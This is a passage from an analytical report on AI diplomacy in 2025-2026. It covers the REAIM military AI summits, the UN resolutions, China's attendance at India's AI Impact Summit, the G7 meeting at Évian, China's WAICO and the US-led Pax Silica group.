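The third summit took place on 4 and 5 February 2026, after a delay of several months. This time the hosts left the nuclear passage out of the summit's text, Pathways to Action, although an expert commission with a Dutch mandate had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear use. RSIS thought the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. When Mexico put a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems to the UN General Assembly in 2025, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

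Removing the passage did not bring China back. Either China had further objections, or by 2026 it saw less reason to join. The omission may have helped secure support from other nuclear-armed states, since Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the new text.

Pathways to Action contains 20 principles. Governments affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments, and robust testing and operator training. They also encouraged each other to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", as Dawn reported.

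Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 signed on the day. RSIS counted 40 endorsers later that month, and the list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45.

| Summit | Text | Countries present | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 80 | 57 to just over 60, depending on the count | Endorsed | Endorsed |
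| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 96 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 later | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The American refusal had little to do with the wording. A month earlier, the US Department of War had issued an AI strategy that called for "hard-nosed realism" and accepted no limit on military AI beyond "any lawful use". Just Security describes the US government as having lost interest in building international norms of any kind.

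The change in Washington also affected other governments. Delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The Spanish list of endorsing countries gives some support to this. It includes 22 of the EU's 27 members, but not Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland or Slovakia. The first four border Russia and depend heavily on American protection. But Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, are on the list.

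Among the main middle powers, Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland endorsed Pathways to Action. India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, the three that belong to BRICS, are not on the list. The United States and China both took part when the series began, but its support now comes mainly from European states and American allies in Asia.

### The American declaration and the UN resolution

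Two other texts compete with REAIM for governments' attention, or complement it. The United States launched the first, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the summit in The Hague. It is a voluntary set of norms for armed forces. Close to 60 governments had joined by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

About as many governments endorsed the declaration as endorsed REAIM's text in Seoul, and many joined both. The declaration's supporters held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, which kept them in more continuous contact than a summit every year or two would. But they depended on Washington to organise the process, and Just Security reports that it stopped when the administration changed in 2025. REAIM also lost American support, but Spain still held the next summit, which is a practical argument for letting several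 smaller states share the work.

The Netherlands and South Korea took the other text to the UN General Assembly. Soon after the Seoul summit, they introduced a resolution on military AI and international peace and security, which put the subject on the Assembly's agenda and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. A second resolution, in 2025, arranged three days of informal talks, which governments and campaign groups held in Geneva in June 2026. On 30 October 2026, an Assembly committee adopted a third version with 171 states in favour, according to Nguyen's article for the South Korean government's website, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The new version provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible use.

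Nearly four times as many states supported the resolution as endorsed Pathways to Action. Much of the difference arises because voting for the resolution means supporting reports and meetings, while endorsing the summit text means accepting principles for a country's own armed forces. The UN also includes many countries that never attended a REAIM summit, and working through it meets a request China made in 2023.

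The United States supported the first resolution but voted against the second in October 2025, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology and American forces. The Assembly decides by majority, so the United States could not block the resolution alone, as it could have at the weapons convention. Majority voting has also helped supporters of limits on autonomous weapons, who won 163 votes there in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

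### Whether norms need the largest militaries

Sceptics of REAIM point out that none of the three largest military powers supports its latest text, and that one of them, the United States, produces much of the world's AI technology. Just Security concludes that it has become even harder for the norms to spread quickly worldwide. Sceptics argue that the texts mostly restrain the governments that least needed it, while the states most able to build dangerous systems carry on.

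The list of endorsers only partly supports that. It includes Iceland and Malta, but also Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which both armies use AI-guided drones, and Turkey, a major drone exporter. Britain, France and South Korea have large modern forces. These governments' choices about targeting software affect people's lives, so a norm that changed their conduct would be worth having even if the United States and China ignored it.

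It is unclear whether the norms change conduct. The texts are voluntary and do not provide for inspections, and a government can withhold information on grounds of national security. No public evidence shows that an endorser has cancelled or redesigned a weapon because of them. *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, describes growing calls for middle powers such as Australia, which endorsed Pathways to Action, to speed up military AI and shorten their regulatory processes. If a rival accepts no limits, a defence ministry will find it hard to defend a testing rule that delays a new system by a year.

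Defenders answer that some of these rules benefit the states that adopt them. An army wants software that works in battle and operators who understand it, so it gains little from skipping tests just because its enemy does. This argument is persuasive for rules on reliability and training, but weaker for restraints that reduce a military advantage, such as slowing an attack so that a person can check the target.

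They also argue, with better evidence, that the summits prepare for later agreement. The founders took the subject from a conference in Seoul to the General Assembly within weeks, and two years later 171 states voted to continue. Just Security suggests that REAIM could also work out how to apply broad principles, now that the American declaration no longer does so. A future US administration that wanted to return would find definitions and testing practices that other governments had already tried.

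This kind of preparation also carries a risk, because the longer the endorsers refine their norms without China and the United States, the more either country will have to accept or reopen if it returns. China objected to one passage in a text from a summit that American allies hosted, while the United States now objects to the whole process. RSIS favours moving away from new documents altogether and concentrating on putting safeguards into practice. The hosts in A Coruña closed the summit without announcing a fourth.

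## India invites China to New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 February 2026. It was the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in a developing country. India invited China although the two are strategic rivals and had a deadly border clash in 2020. The United States and China both endorsed a declaration on civilian AI there, just over two weeks after declining to endorse the military text in A Coruña.

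### Why India sent the invitation

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, confirmed at a press briefing on 29 December 2025 that India had formally invited China. He did not say whether China would attend, according to Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025).

India had banned dozens of Chinese apps, including TikTok, on security grounds after the border clash, but relations had been improving for several months. Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Xi Jinping in Tianjin in August 2025, and direct flights and tourist visas then resumed, according to IANS's *China likely to send delegation to India’s AI Summit amid improving ties*. Indian press reports mostly treated the invitation as another sign of better relations, whereas the argument in Britain in 2023 had been about spying.

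India also had precedent for inviting China. Britain, South Korea and France had all included China in some form, and India sent invitations to around 140 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit*. Leaving China off such a long list would have been harder to explain than including it.

India's other motive was to speak for developing countries. Krishnan told CSIS in *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), an interview three weeks before the briefing, that AI was the one opportunity many of them had to "leapfrog" stages of development. He also said India had tried to move the summit's emphasis from safety towards human development. At the briefing he warned that AI might become concentrated in a few places and companies, according to Northeast Herald's *Big tech bigger diplomacy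 India invites China to AI Impact Summit*.

This aim made China both a useful and an awkward guest. China wants to speak for the same countries, many of which had backed its UN resolution on building AI capacity, but it is also one of the few places where AI is concentrated. Zhu Rongsheng, a Chinese researcher, told Global Times that India hoped to raise its standing and appear neutral by inviting both leading AI powers. He added that India was short of computing power and needed foreign partners. Chinese state media have reason to present India as needy, but Zhu's claim about standing and neutrality fits how India promoted the summit.

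### China accepts, six days before the opening

The first public sign that China would attend came on 4 February, when George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said the Indian embassy in Beijing had been in touch to arrange visas for Chinese representatives. Neither the embassy nor China's science ministry confirmed this.

*China to Join US at India's Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported on 10 February that India's consul general in Shanghai, Pratik Mathur, had announced on WeChat that China would take part. Mathur credited "growing positive momentum" in relations, according to NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*. In 2023 the host also announced China's acceptance six days before the summit opened. Accepting late lets Beijing watch how relations develop before it commits, and leaves the host little time to plan for China's attendance.

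### How absent was China?

The summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, China's biggest holiday. *Time* magazine's correspondent in Delhi wrote that China was "all but absent" (Perrigo 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). China's delegation was smaller than the one it sent to Paris a year earlier and made fewer speeches and announcements, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS.

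Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the delegation. Wu Zhaohui held the same post when he went to Bletchley, but China sent a vice-premier to Paris. Chen addressed the plenary on 19 February and held talks with other delegations, according to an account from China's science ministry published by I-AIIG (2026), a governance institute at Tsinghua University. Foreign ministry officials also came, and a Tsinghua researcher joined a side event on frontier AI safety. The science ministry naturally wanted to show that China had taken part, but these details are specific enough to suggest that "all but absent" describes how visible the delegation was.

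The holiday is the obvious explanation for the small delegation. India had announced the dates before it confirmed the invitation, and they also clashed with the start of Ramadan, an inconvenience for many of the developing countries India was courting. The choice of week therefore looks careless rather than aimed at China. Beijing may instead have wanted to keep a low profile. IAPS cites reports from before the summit that China meant to observe and learn without dominating the discussion. Sending a more senior delegate would also have added to the prestige of India, a rival. Beijing has not said which explanation is right.

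### The American speech and the American endorsement

More than 20 heads of state or government attended the summit, including the presidents of France and Brazil, but the American and Chinese presidents did not. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, led the American delegation. In a speech on 20 February, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that rules for AI must be local, and complained that the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance maintained an atmosphere of fear.

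Kratsios spent most of the speech promoting American AI to other governments. He told them that complete self-sufficiency in AI was unrealistic, but that they could have "real AI sovereignty" by buying the best technology and controlling it themselves. He announced loans and grants to help poorer countries buy American systems, technical volunteers to help install them, and a programme to include partner countries' own companies in the packages. He said America was "the only AI superpower willing and able" to help this way, a comparison that could only refer to China.

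Kratsios also warned governments against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". The next day the United States endorsed a declaration with no concrete commitments. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the United States may be open to voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That is plausible, though one endorsement is weak evidence of a policy. The United States was also seeking India's business and its help against China, and on the day of the speech India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing supplies of chips and critical minerals. Refusing to endorse India's declaration would have soured the summit without gaining the United States anything.

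### What the declaration contains

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi Declaration with its list of endorsers. The text has seven themes:

- access to AI resources such as computing power
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- the use of AI in science
- access to services for all parts of society
- skills and retraining
- energy efficiency

Under most themes, governments mention a voluntary project that the summit's working groups prepared. These projects include a charter on spreading access to AI, a shared library of tools and tests for trustworthy systems, and a network linking scientific institutions that use AI. The network came from a working group that Singapore, India and Canada co-chaired, according to *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), published by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development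 and Information.

The governments committed to little. They "take note of" seven projects and papers, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that something exists without approving it. They promise no money, set no deadlines and require no progress reports. They come closest to the subject of Bletchley when they say that understanding AI's "potential security aspects remains important". The text does not use the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier", or mention human rights or the United Nations.

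These omissions help explain why both superpowers could endorse the text. In Paris the United States had reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateral bodies and to references to inclusivity and diversity. India's text refers instead to "national sovereignty" and "industry-led voluntary measures". China had stayed out of texts that involved governments in testing frontier models, and India's text includes no such role for governments. India deserves some credit for avoiding known objections, but it did so by leaving out the disputed subjects, and nothing on record shows that it persuaded either country to accept something it had opposed.

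### Counting the endorsers

On 20 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected at least 70 signatories. The declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day after most people expected it. Reports gave different totals for the signatories, partly because more countries joined and partly because some journalists counted organisations as well as countries.

| Date in 2026 | Countries | Organisations | Total | Newly joined |
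|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 86 | 2 | 88 | First list |
| Between 21 and 24 February | 87 | 2 | 89 | Bangladesh |
| 24 February | 89 | 2 | 91 | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
| By 31 May | 90 | 2 | 92 | Colombia |

Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives the first count. India's state broadcaster, in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), reported the same list as 88 "countries and international organisations". The total of 89 comes from an interim list on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which includes Bangladesh but not the two countries that joined next. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives the figure for 24 February, and the foreign ministry's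 later list adds Colombia. The two organisations are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

All nine of the main middle powers endorsed the declaration. It was the first text from this series since Bletchley that both the United States and China endorsed. It had more than three times as many endorsers as Bletchley's declaration, including Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Iran, and the United States and Cuba. Governments with so little in common could all join because the text, which was even less substantive than Bletchley's, required almost nothing of them.

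### Endorsement by a nearly absent state

The declaration begins by describing its participants as "gathered in New Delhi on 19 February 2026", but by then they had nothing left to negotiate. On 10 February, the day China's acceptance became news, officials in Brussels circulated a revised draft to EU member states (Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026)). The final version differs from that draft only in minor spelling and grammar corrections and the list of endorsers, so the size of Chen's delegation in Delhi made no difference to the wording.

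China had a chance to influence the text earlier. Liang Zheng, a vice-dean at the Tsinghua institute, was the Chinese expert in the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency. I-AIIG reports that he joined several rounds of consultation and made detailed recommendations on the group's results and the summit's final documents. It is not known how many of them India adopted. Still, an expert who comments on drafts for weeks may affect a declaration more than a vice-premier who attends the summit, even though a count of attendees would not include the expert.

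The invitation shows that India wanted both superpowers on its guest list and better relations with Beijing. China's modest attendance shows either that Beijing gave the meeting a low priority or that few officials wanted to travel at Lunar New Year. Its endorsement shows that Beijing had no serious objection to the wording and saw some benefit in joining, perhaps goodwill in India and among developing countries. None of this is evidence that the summit changed Chinese policy.

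In Seoul in 2024, China declined to endorse a ministers' statement on testing dangerous models. In New Delhi it took little part and endorsed a text that avoided the subject. Beijing seems to care more about what a declaration would require than about how senior its delegate is or how long he stays. A host may be able to get China's endorsement of a modest text with only a minor Chinese delegation, but if it wants China to accept limits on frontier AI, it will need Chinese officials to join the talks well before the summit opens.

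### Carney's speech and the idea of a coalition

Many delegates in New Delhi were discussing whether middle powers should form a coalition instead of mediating between the United States and China. Members would pool their money, computing power and markets so that they depended less on either country.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had advocated the idea a month earlier. On 20 January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the world order had suffered a "rupture" and that great powers now acted without constraint. He said middle powers like Canada "aren't powerless" and could build a new order around values such as human rights, solidarity and the territorial integrity of states (Carney (2026), in *‘The Old Order is Not Coming Back’*). President Trump had recently threatened to take Greenland, part of the kingdom of Denmark, an American ally. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI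 researcher at Cambridge, said many of his American colleagues did not grasp how much this had changed things for Europe and others (Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

Alanoca and Okolo describe India's government as championing middle powers as a "third path of influence" in the wake of Carney's speech. In *India AI Impact Summit*, Mahapatra (2026) explains the practical proposal: most governments cannot match the spending of large technology companies, but they can combine public investment, targeted rules and partnerships to build some capability of their own. Her example of the Indian company Sarvam AI also shows that this independence is partial, since Sarvam built one of its models by further training an open model from the French company Mistral.

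Canada tried to put itself at the centre of such a group. It had signed a joint declaration with Germany and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, and its AI minister used the summit to discuss partnerships with Indian officials. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, describes Canada as a potential "anchor" for a middle-power alternative but criticises it for arriving in New Delhi without a working AI law or meaningful protections for workers. Parliament had considered a privacy and AI bill, C-27, but it died after years of controversy. The institute blames an industry-dominated consultation that excluded workers and civil society.

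This criticism matters more if Canada joins a coalition to set common standards, as the institute hopes, because it would be asking partners to defend rules it had not adopted at home. It would matter little if Canada only wanted to host or mediate, since Britain had no AI law either when it brought the United States and China together at Bletchley. The institute also wants coalition members to attach binding conditions on data and workers' rights to their trade agreements. A government that could not pass its own bill might struggle to do that, especially as American technology lobbyists complaining about foreign regulation have made Canada one of their main targets.

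The summit did not produce a coalition. Nolan reports that people who had hoped for one enjoyed the conversations but were disappointed by the lack of concrete progress. Writing during the summit, Sinha (2026) argued in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* that India could have used the event to get middle powers to pool resources and share markets, but chose to court investment from American companies. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told *Time* that countries other than the United States and China had little leverage anyway.

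The governments also meant different things by independence. IAPS found that India wanted to build AI at home, France wanted freedom from a few dominant suppliers, and the United States wanted everyone to run American technology under local control. Canada and India also differed over China. Carney's coalition would rest on human rights, which makes Chinese membership hard to imagine, while India had invited China and presented itself as a bridge. A group led by Canada and India would have to choose between these approaches.

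### Companies in front, civil society at the side

Companies benefited from the week. Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India over two years. Modi posed for photographs with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several policymakers told Nolan that the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, the companies made mild promises to publish anonymous data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in neglected languages. In Seoul, companies had promised not to release models whose risks they could not keep within limits. IAPS calls the change a retreat, though it notes that several companies never published the safety plans they had promised in Seoul. Amlan Mohanty, who advises the Indian government, defended the new approach, saying the summit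 took "a very expansive view of what safety means", including effects on jobs (Jett and Perlo (2026), in *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*). Data on jobs would be useful to governments, but they could not use it to determine whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Civil society groups had more trouble being heard. India opened the summit to the public, and attendance estimates range from 250,000 to 600,000. Yet Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, pointed out that organisers kept civil society organisations out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives spoke. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day. Sinha cites an analysis of the programme by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights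 group, which found that subjects such as privacy and discrimination got no more room despite the talk of "democratising" AI.

India argues in its defence that earlier summits were by invitation only, while this one let hundreds of thousands of people, many of them young engineers, hear leading figures in the field. That widened the audience but gave the public no say in the declaration, which governments had almost finished before the summit began. Better seats for campaigners on the fourth day would not have changed the text. Alanoca and Okolo therefore ask the next host, Switzerland, to involve civil society in designing the agenda for Geneva in 2027, and to choose dates on which people from every region can travel.

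## The G7 meets without China, and two rival groups recruit members, November 2025 to August 2026

In November 2025, while India was preparing its AI summit, Bloomberg reported that President Emmanuel Macron might invite Xi Jinping to the G7 leaders' summit, which France was due to chair in Évian-les-Bains the following June. AI summits have no fixed membership and already include many countries, so inviting China to one is easier than inviting it to the G7, a group of seven democracies that meets partly to discuss China.

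Macron wanted to talk to Xi about trade and growth, and AI had little to do with the invitation. Japan objected, as it had in 2023, and the leaders discussed access to the most advanced American models without China present. By the end of July 2026, many middle powers had joined one of two new groups, one led by Washington and the other by Beijing.

### Macron's idea and Japan's objection

France informally raised the idea of inviting Xi Jinping to the G7 with Germany, which supported it, according to the Bloomberg report cited in Asia Business Daily's *Japan Urges Caution Over France's Consideration of Inviting Xi Jinping to G7*. France had already invited Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, when it hosted the G8 in Évian in 2003.

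Ifri's *The G7 Leaders' Summit in France* (2026), a commentary from a French research institute, explains the reasoning behind the French agenda. Macron's government believed that the United States consumed too much, China produced too much and Europe invested too little, and that these imbalances could together cause a severe economic crisis. Accounting supports including China in that discussion. A country's current account balance equals its saving minus its investment, and the balances of all countries add up to zero. The United States therefore cannot reduce its deficit unless the rest of the world reduces its combined surplus, much of which is China's. South Korea faced the same problem at the 2010 G20 summit, but China was already a G20 member.

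On 3 December 2025, as Macron began a state visit to China, the newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported that Japan had urged caution about inviting China to the G7 summit. Japanese officials feared that the leaders would struggle to discuss problems involving China if Xi was present. Two days later Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi said Japan valued the unity of the G7, whose members shared "basic values and strategic interests" (Jiji Press' *Japan Wary of Potential G-7 Summit Invite to China* (2025)). A senior Japanese official told Jiji Press that a G7 meeting was a chance "to send a clear message to China". Relations between Japan and China were already tense because Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had suggested that Japan might intervene in a conflict over Taiwan.

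Japan's objection in 2023 had been largely about timing, and the G7 addressed much of it by finishing its AI code before the Bletchley summit. The objection in 2025 was to inviting China at all, so a later date would not have helped.

The agreements at Évian give some support to Japan's practical argument. The leaders committed to relying on China for no more than 60% of their rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, by 2030. Japan led an initiative to stockpile critical minerals jointly. The leaders also opposed attempts to change the status quo by force in the Taiwan Strait and the East and South China Seas. Settling any of this in front of Xi would have been awkward. France could have invited him to a single session on economic imbalances, much as Britain had divided its sessions at Bletchley, but that would not have addressed Japan's other concern, the signal an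 invitation would send.

### Xi's response and the video conference

Macron met Xi in Beijing on 4 December and said he was willing to increase cooperation between the G7 and China on economic imbalances. At the time, neither government would say whether he had invited Xi to Évian. Ifri has since written that Macron did invite Xi during the visit and that Xi's response was not positive.

Xi's reasons are not public. As a guest, he would probably have heard complaints about Chinese overproduction from seven governments that had already agreed on their position. China could already discuss the world economy at the G20, where it is a full member, and at APEC, which it was about to chair.

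The G7 and its partner countries met China by video conference instead of at the Évian summit. The conference, called the Global Convergence for Growth Summit, took place on 11 June 2026, four days before Évian. One purpose was to engage China before the Europeans took tougher decisions in their trade disputes with it. The conference led to no major announcements, though Ifri says observers saw the meeting itself as a sign of a more balanced G7 approach to China. This reading is generous, because within a week the G7 leaders had agreed to reduce their dependence on Chinese minerals.

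The video conference solved France's problem as host. China joined a discussion of imbalances, but Xi did not attend the summit itself, so Japan's concerns about his presence did not arise. The conference achieved little, perhaps because each government had to give up very little to take part.

### AI at the leaders' table

France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral AI, along with several start-ups, to the Évian summit, held from 15 to 17 June. Tanner and colleagues call the move unprecedented. The executives discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. All the named companies belong to American groups except Mistral, which is French.

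The United States had recently restricted the use of Anthropic's latest models by non-Americans, including those in friendly countries, and access to AI had become a problem between allies. At the summit, the G7 discussed a mechanism to give selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, but did not settle who would qualify. Ifri describes the mechanism as one of several proposals under consideration.

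The US government was taking a lighter approach at home. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before its release. The order expressly rejected compulsory licensing. An American company could therefore release a model at home without a permit, but the US government could still cut off a foreign customer's access to it.

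The trusted-partner idea would let Washington alone grant or withhold something valuable to middle powers. A country hoping to qualify would have to consider how Washington viewed its dealings with China, perhaps including any invitation to a summit. No government has said such dealings would affect eligibility, but the possibility alone could make a summit host more cautious about inviting China.

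The leaders' texts from Évian did not mention Japan's Hiroshima AI Process, although G7 digital ministers had updated its reporting framework in May. The leaders adopted nine declarations, of which Tanner and colleagues single out one on protecting children online. It called for AI systems suited to the user's age, joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and compatible rules across countries. The leaders also discussed AI supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about AI incidents.

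France also invited India, Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and Egypt. Macron had wanted such partners involved from the outset, and for the first time the officials who prepare the summit held a meeting that included them. Some members resisted because they regarded the G7 as a strategic group. According to Ifri, the partners joined discussions only after the members had reached a general consensus, and could then endorse the resulting statements. Tanner and colleagues say instead that France involved them throughout. If Ifri's more detailed account is right, the partners had little chance to change the statements. All five partners endorsed the declaration on children.

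South Korea is important to the AI supply chain, but it had no more say over these texts than Kenya did. A month later, Kenya and Brazil signed the founding agreement of an organisation in which they would be members rather than guests.

### China founds an organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025)). This was months before the reports about Évian, so WAICO was not a reply to the G7 and is better understood as China's answer to Western-led AI forums in general. Xi promoted the idea at the APEC summit in Gyeongju in November 2025. By June 2026 China was speeding up its preparations and saying that all parties were welcome to join (Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation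 Organization* (2026)).

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Pakistan and Laos each sent a deputy prime minister who was also foreign minister, Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister responsible for AI, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. The founders included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

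Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while diplomats posted to China signed for the other six (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, summarises WAICO's founding agreement in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies. Any state may join, and the Council can grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. Observer status could suit a middle power that wants to follow the discussions without appearing to side with China.

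The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, national sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations. SESEC lists three priorities for its work:

- building AI capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and exchanges on policy
- matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and building open-source AI together
- supporting the UN's role and a "fair and equitable" system of global governance

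The second priority is the most commercial. A ministry that wants software for its hospitals or farms could use WAICO to find a supplier. China is well placed to provide many of these suppliers because it hosts WAICO and is the strongest AI developer among the members.

SESEC reports that WAICO was still deciding its leadership and governance after the signing. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first of the then 38 founding members to do so (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational. The AI summits, by contrast, have produced declarations that governments endorse at once and never have to ratify. A treaty organisation takes longer to start, but it can keep working between conferences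 and does not need a new host every year.

### A forum for excluded states

China's supporters present WAICO as a forum for countries that other bodies left out. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, says in *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) that WAICO gives developing countries stronger representation in AI governance. The membership partly supports this. Of the 37 countries that had signed by the end of July, only China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and only Kenya belongs to the network of government institutes that test advanced models.

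This argument was stronger in 2023 than in 2026. The Paris and New Delhi summits had included far more countries than Bletchley, and the United Nations' first dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, was open to all 193 member states. By the time WAICO appeared, governments had several places to speak about AI, but many still lacked computing power, trained people and affordable systems.

WAICO's promises are aimed at that need. China offered 5,000 training places for developing countries, according to CISS. Xi also announced cooperation centres with other regions and a weather-warning system that uses AI. If the other 36 signatories shared all the training places equally, each would receive about 140. That could make a difference to a small country's civil service but would do little for Indonesia or Brazil.

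Members have been vague about the benefits. In Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's technology ministry said joining reflected its "growing commitment" to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation. The ministry praised the organisation's aims but did not mention a particular project or sum of money. ANKASAM's *China’s WAICO Initiative*, an analysis from a Turkish think tank, suggests that WAICO could become less one-sided as its membership grows. That depends on rules and budgets that members have yet to settle.

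### A route for Chinese standards

Critics see WAICO mainly as a way to spread Chinese standards. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* compares it with the Digital Silk Road, under which Huawei and other companies built telecommunications networks across Asia, Africa and Latin America. The article also reports that Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines.

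Such guidelines could help Chinese companies without mentioning them. If a group of governments adopts a technical standard that matches how Chinese systems already work, Chinese suppliers can meet it at no extra cost, while their competitors have to redesign their products. Once a ministry has bought a system and trained its staff to use it, switching to another becomes expensive.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression group, is more concerned about political norms. He was one of three experts who commented in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, an Asian studies institute in Slovakia. Caster argues that WAICO can matter without replacing existing bodies. By bringing officials together and training them, it could make China's approach seem normal, and members could then promote it elsewhere. He associates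 that approach with state control of information and weak protection for human rights. He also warned Europeans to watch which countries followed Serbia into the organisation. Georgia signed four days before CEIAS published his comments.

Caster admits that China's leadership in AI governance is still more aspiration than fact. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, doubts that WAICO's main purpose is to write norms. On present evidence, she says, it looks mostly like a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and AI models than through documents.

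The third contributor, the economist Alicia García Herrero, says Chinese models might spread because they are increasingly capable and openly available, and because many poorer countries care more about low cost than a small advantage in performance. But she warns that a company that gives away its model cannot charge much for it, so Chinese developers may gain users without earning enough to keep up.

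Blablová's account fits the known facts best. WAICO has a signed agreement and a list of promises, but so far no standards of its own. Governments can download Chinese models without joining the Shanghai-based organisation, but WAICO can add training, official contacts and help in choosing a supplier. These would give Chinese companies an advantage even if the Council never agreed any technical rules. Members may gain useful skills from the same courses that make them more dependent on Chinese systems.

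WAICO's effect on safety depends largely on whether it tests the AI it promotes. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. She thinks members and non-members would benefit if WAICO encouraged stricter testing.

### Pax Silica and the statement on AI

Pax Silica, the American-led group, grew quickly in the same months. It aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy, chips, factories and data centres. Seven countries signed its non-binding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel (*Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank). The US State Department coordinates the group's work.

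Ten more signatories joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

The group says it wants to "reduce coercive dependencies". The Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, notes that this phrase heavily implies coercion by China.

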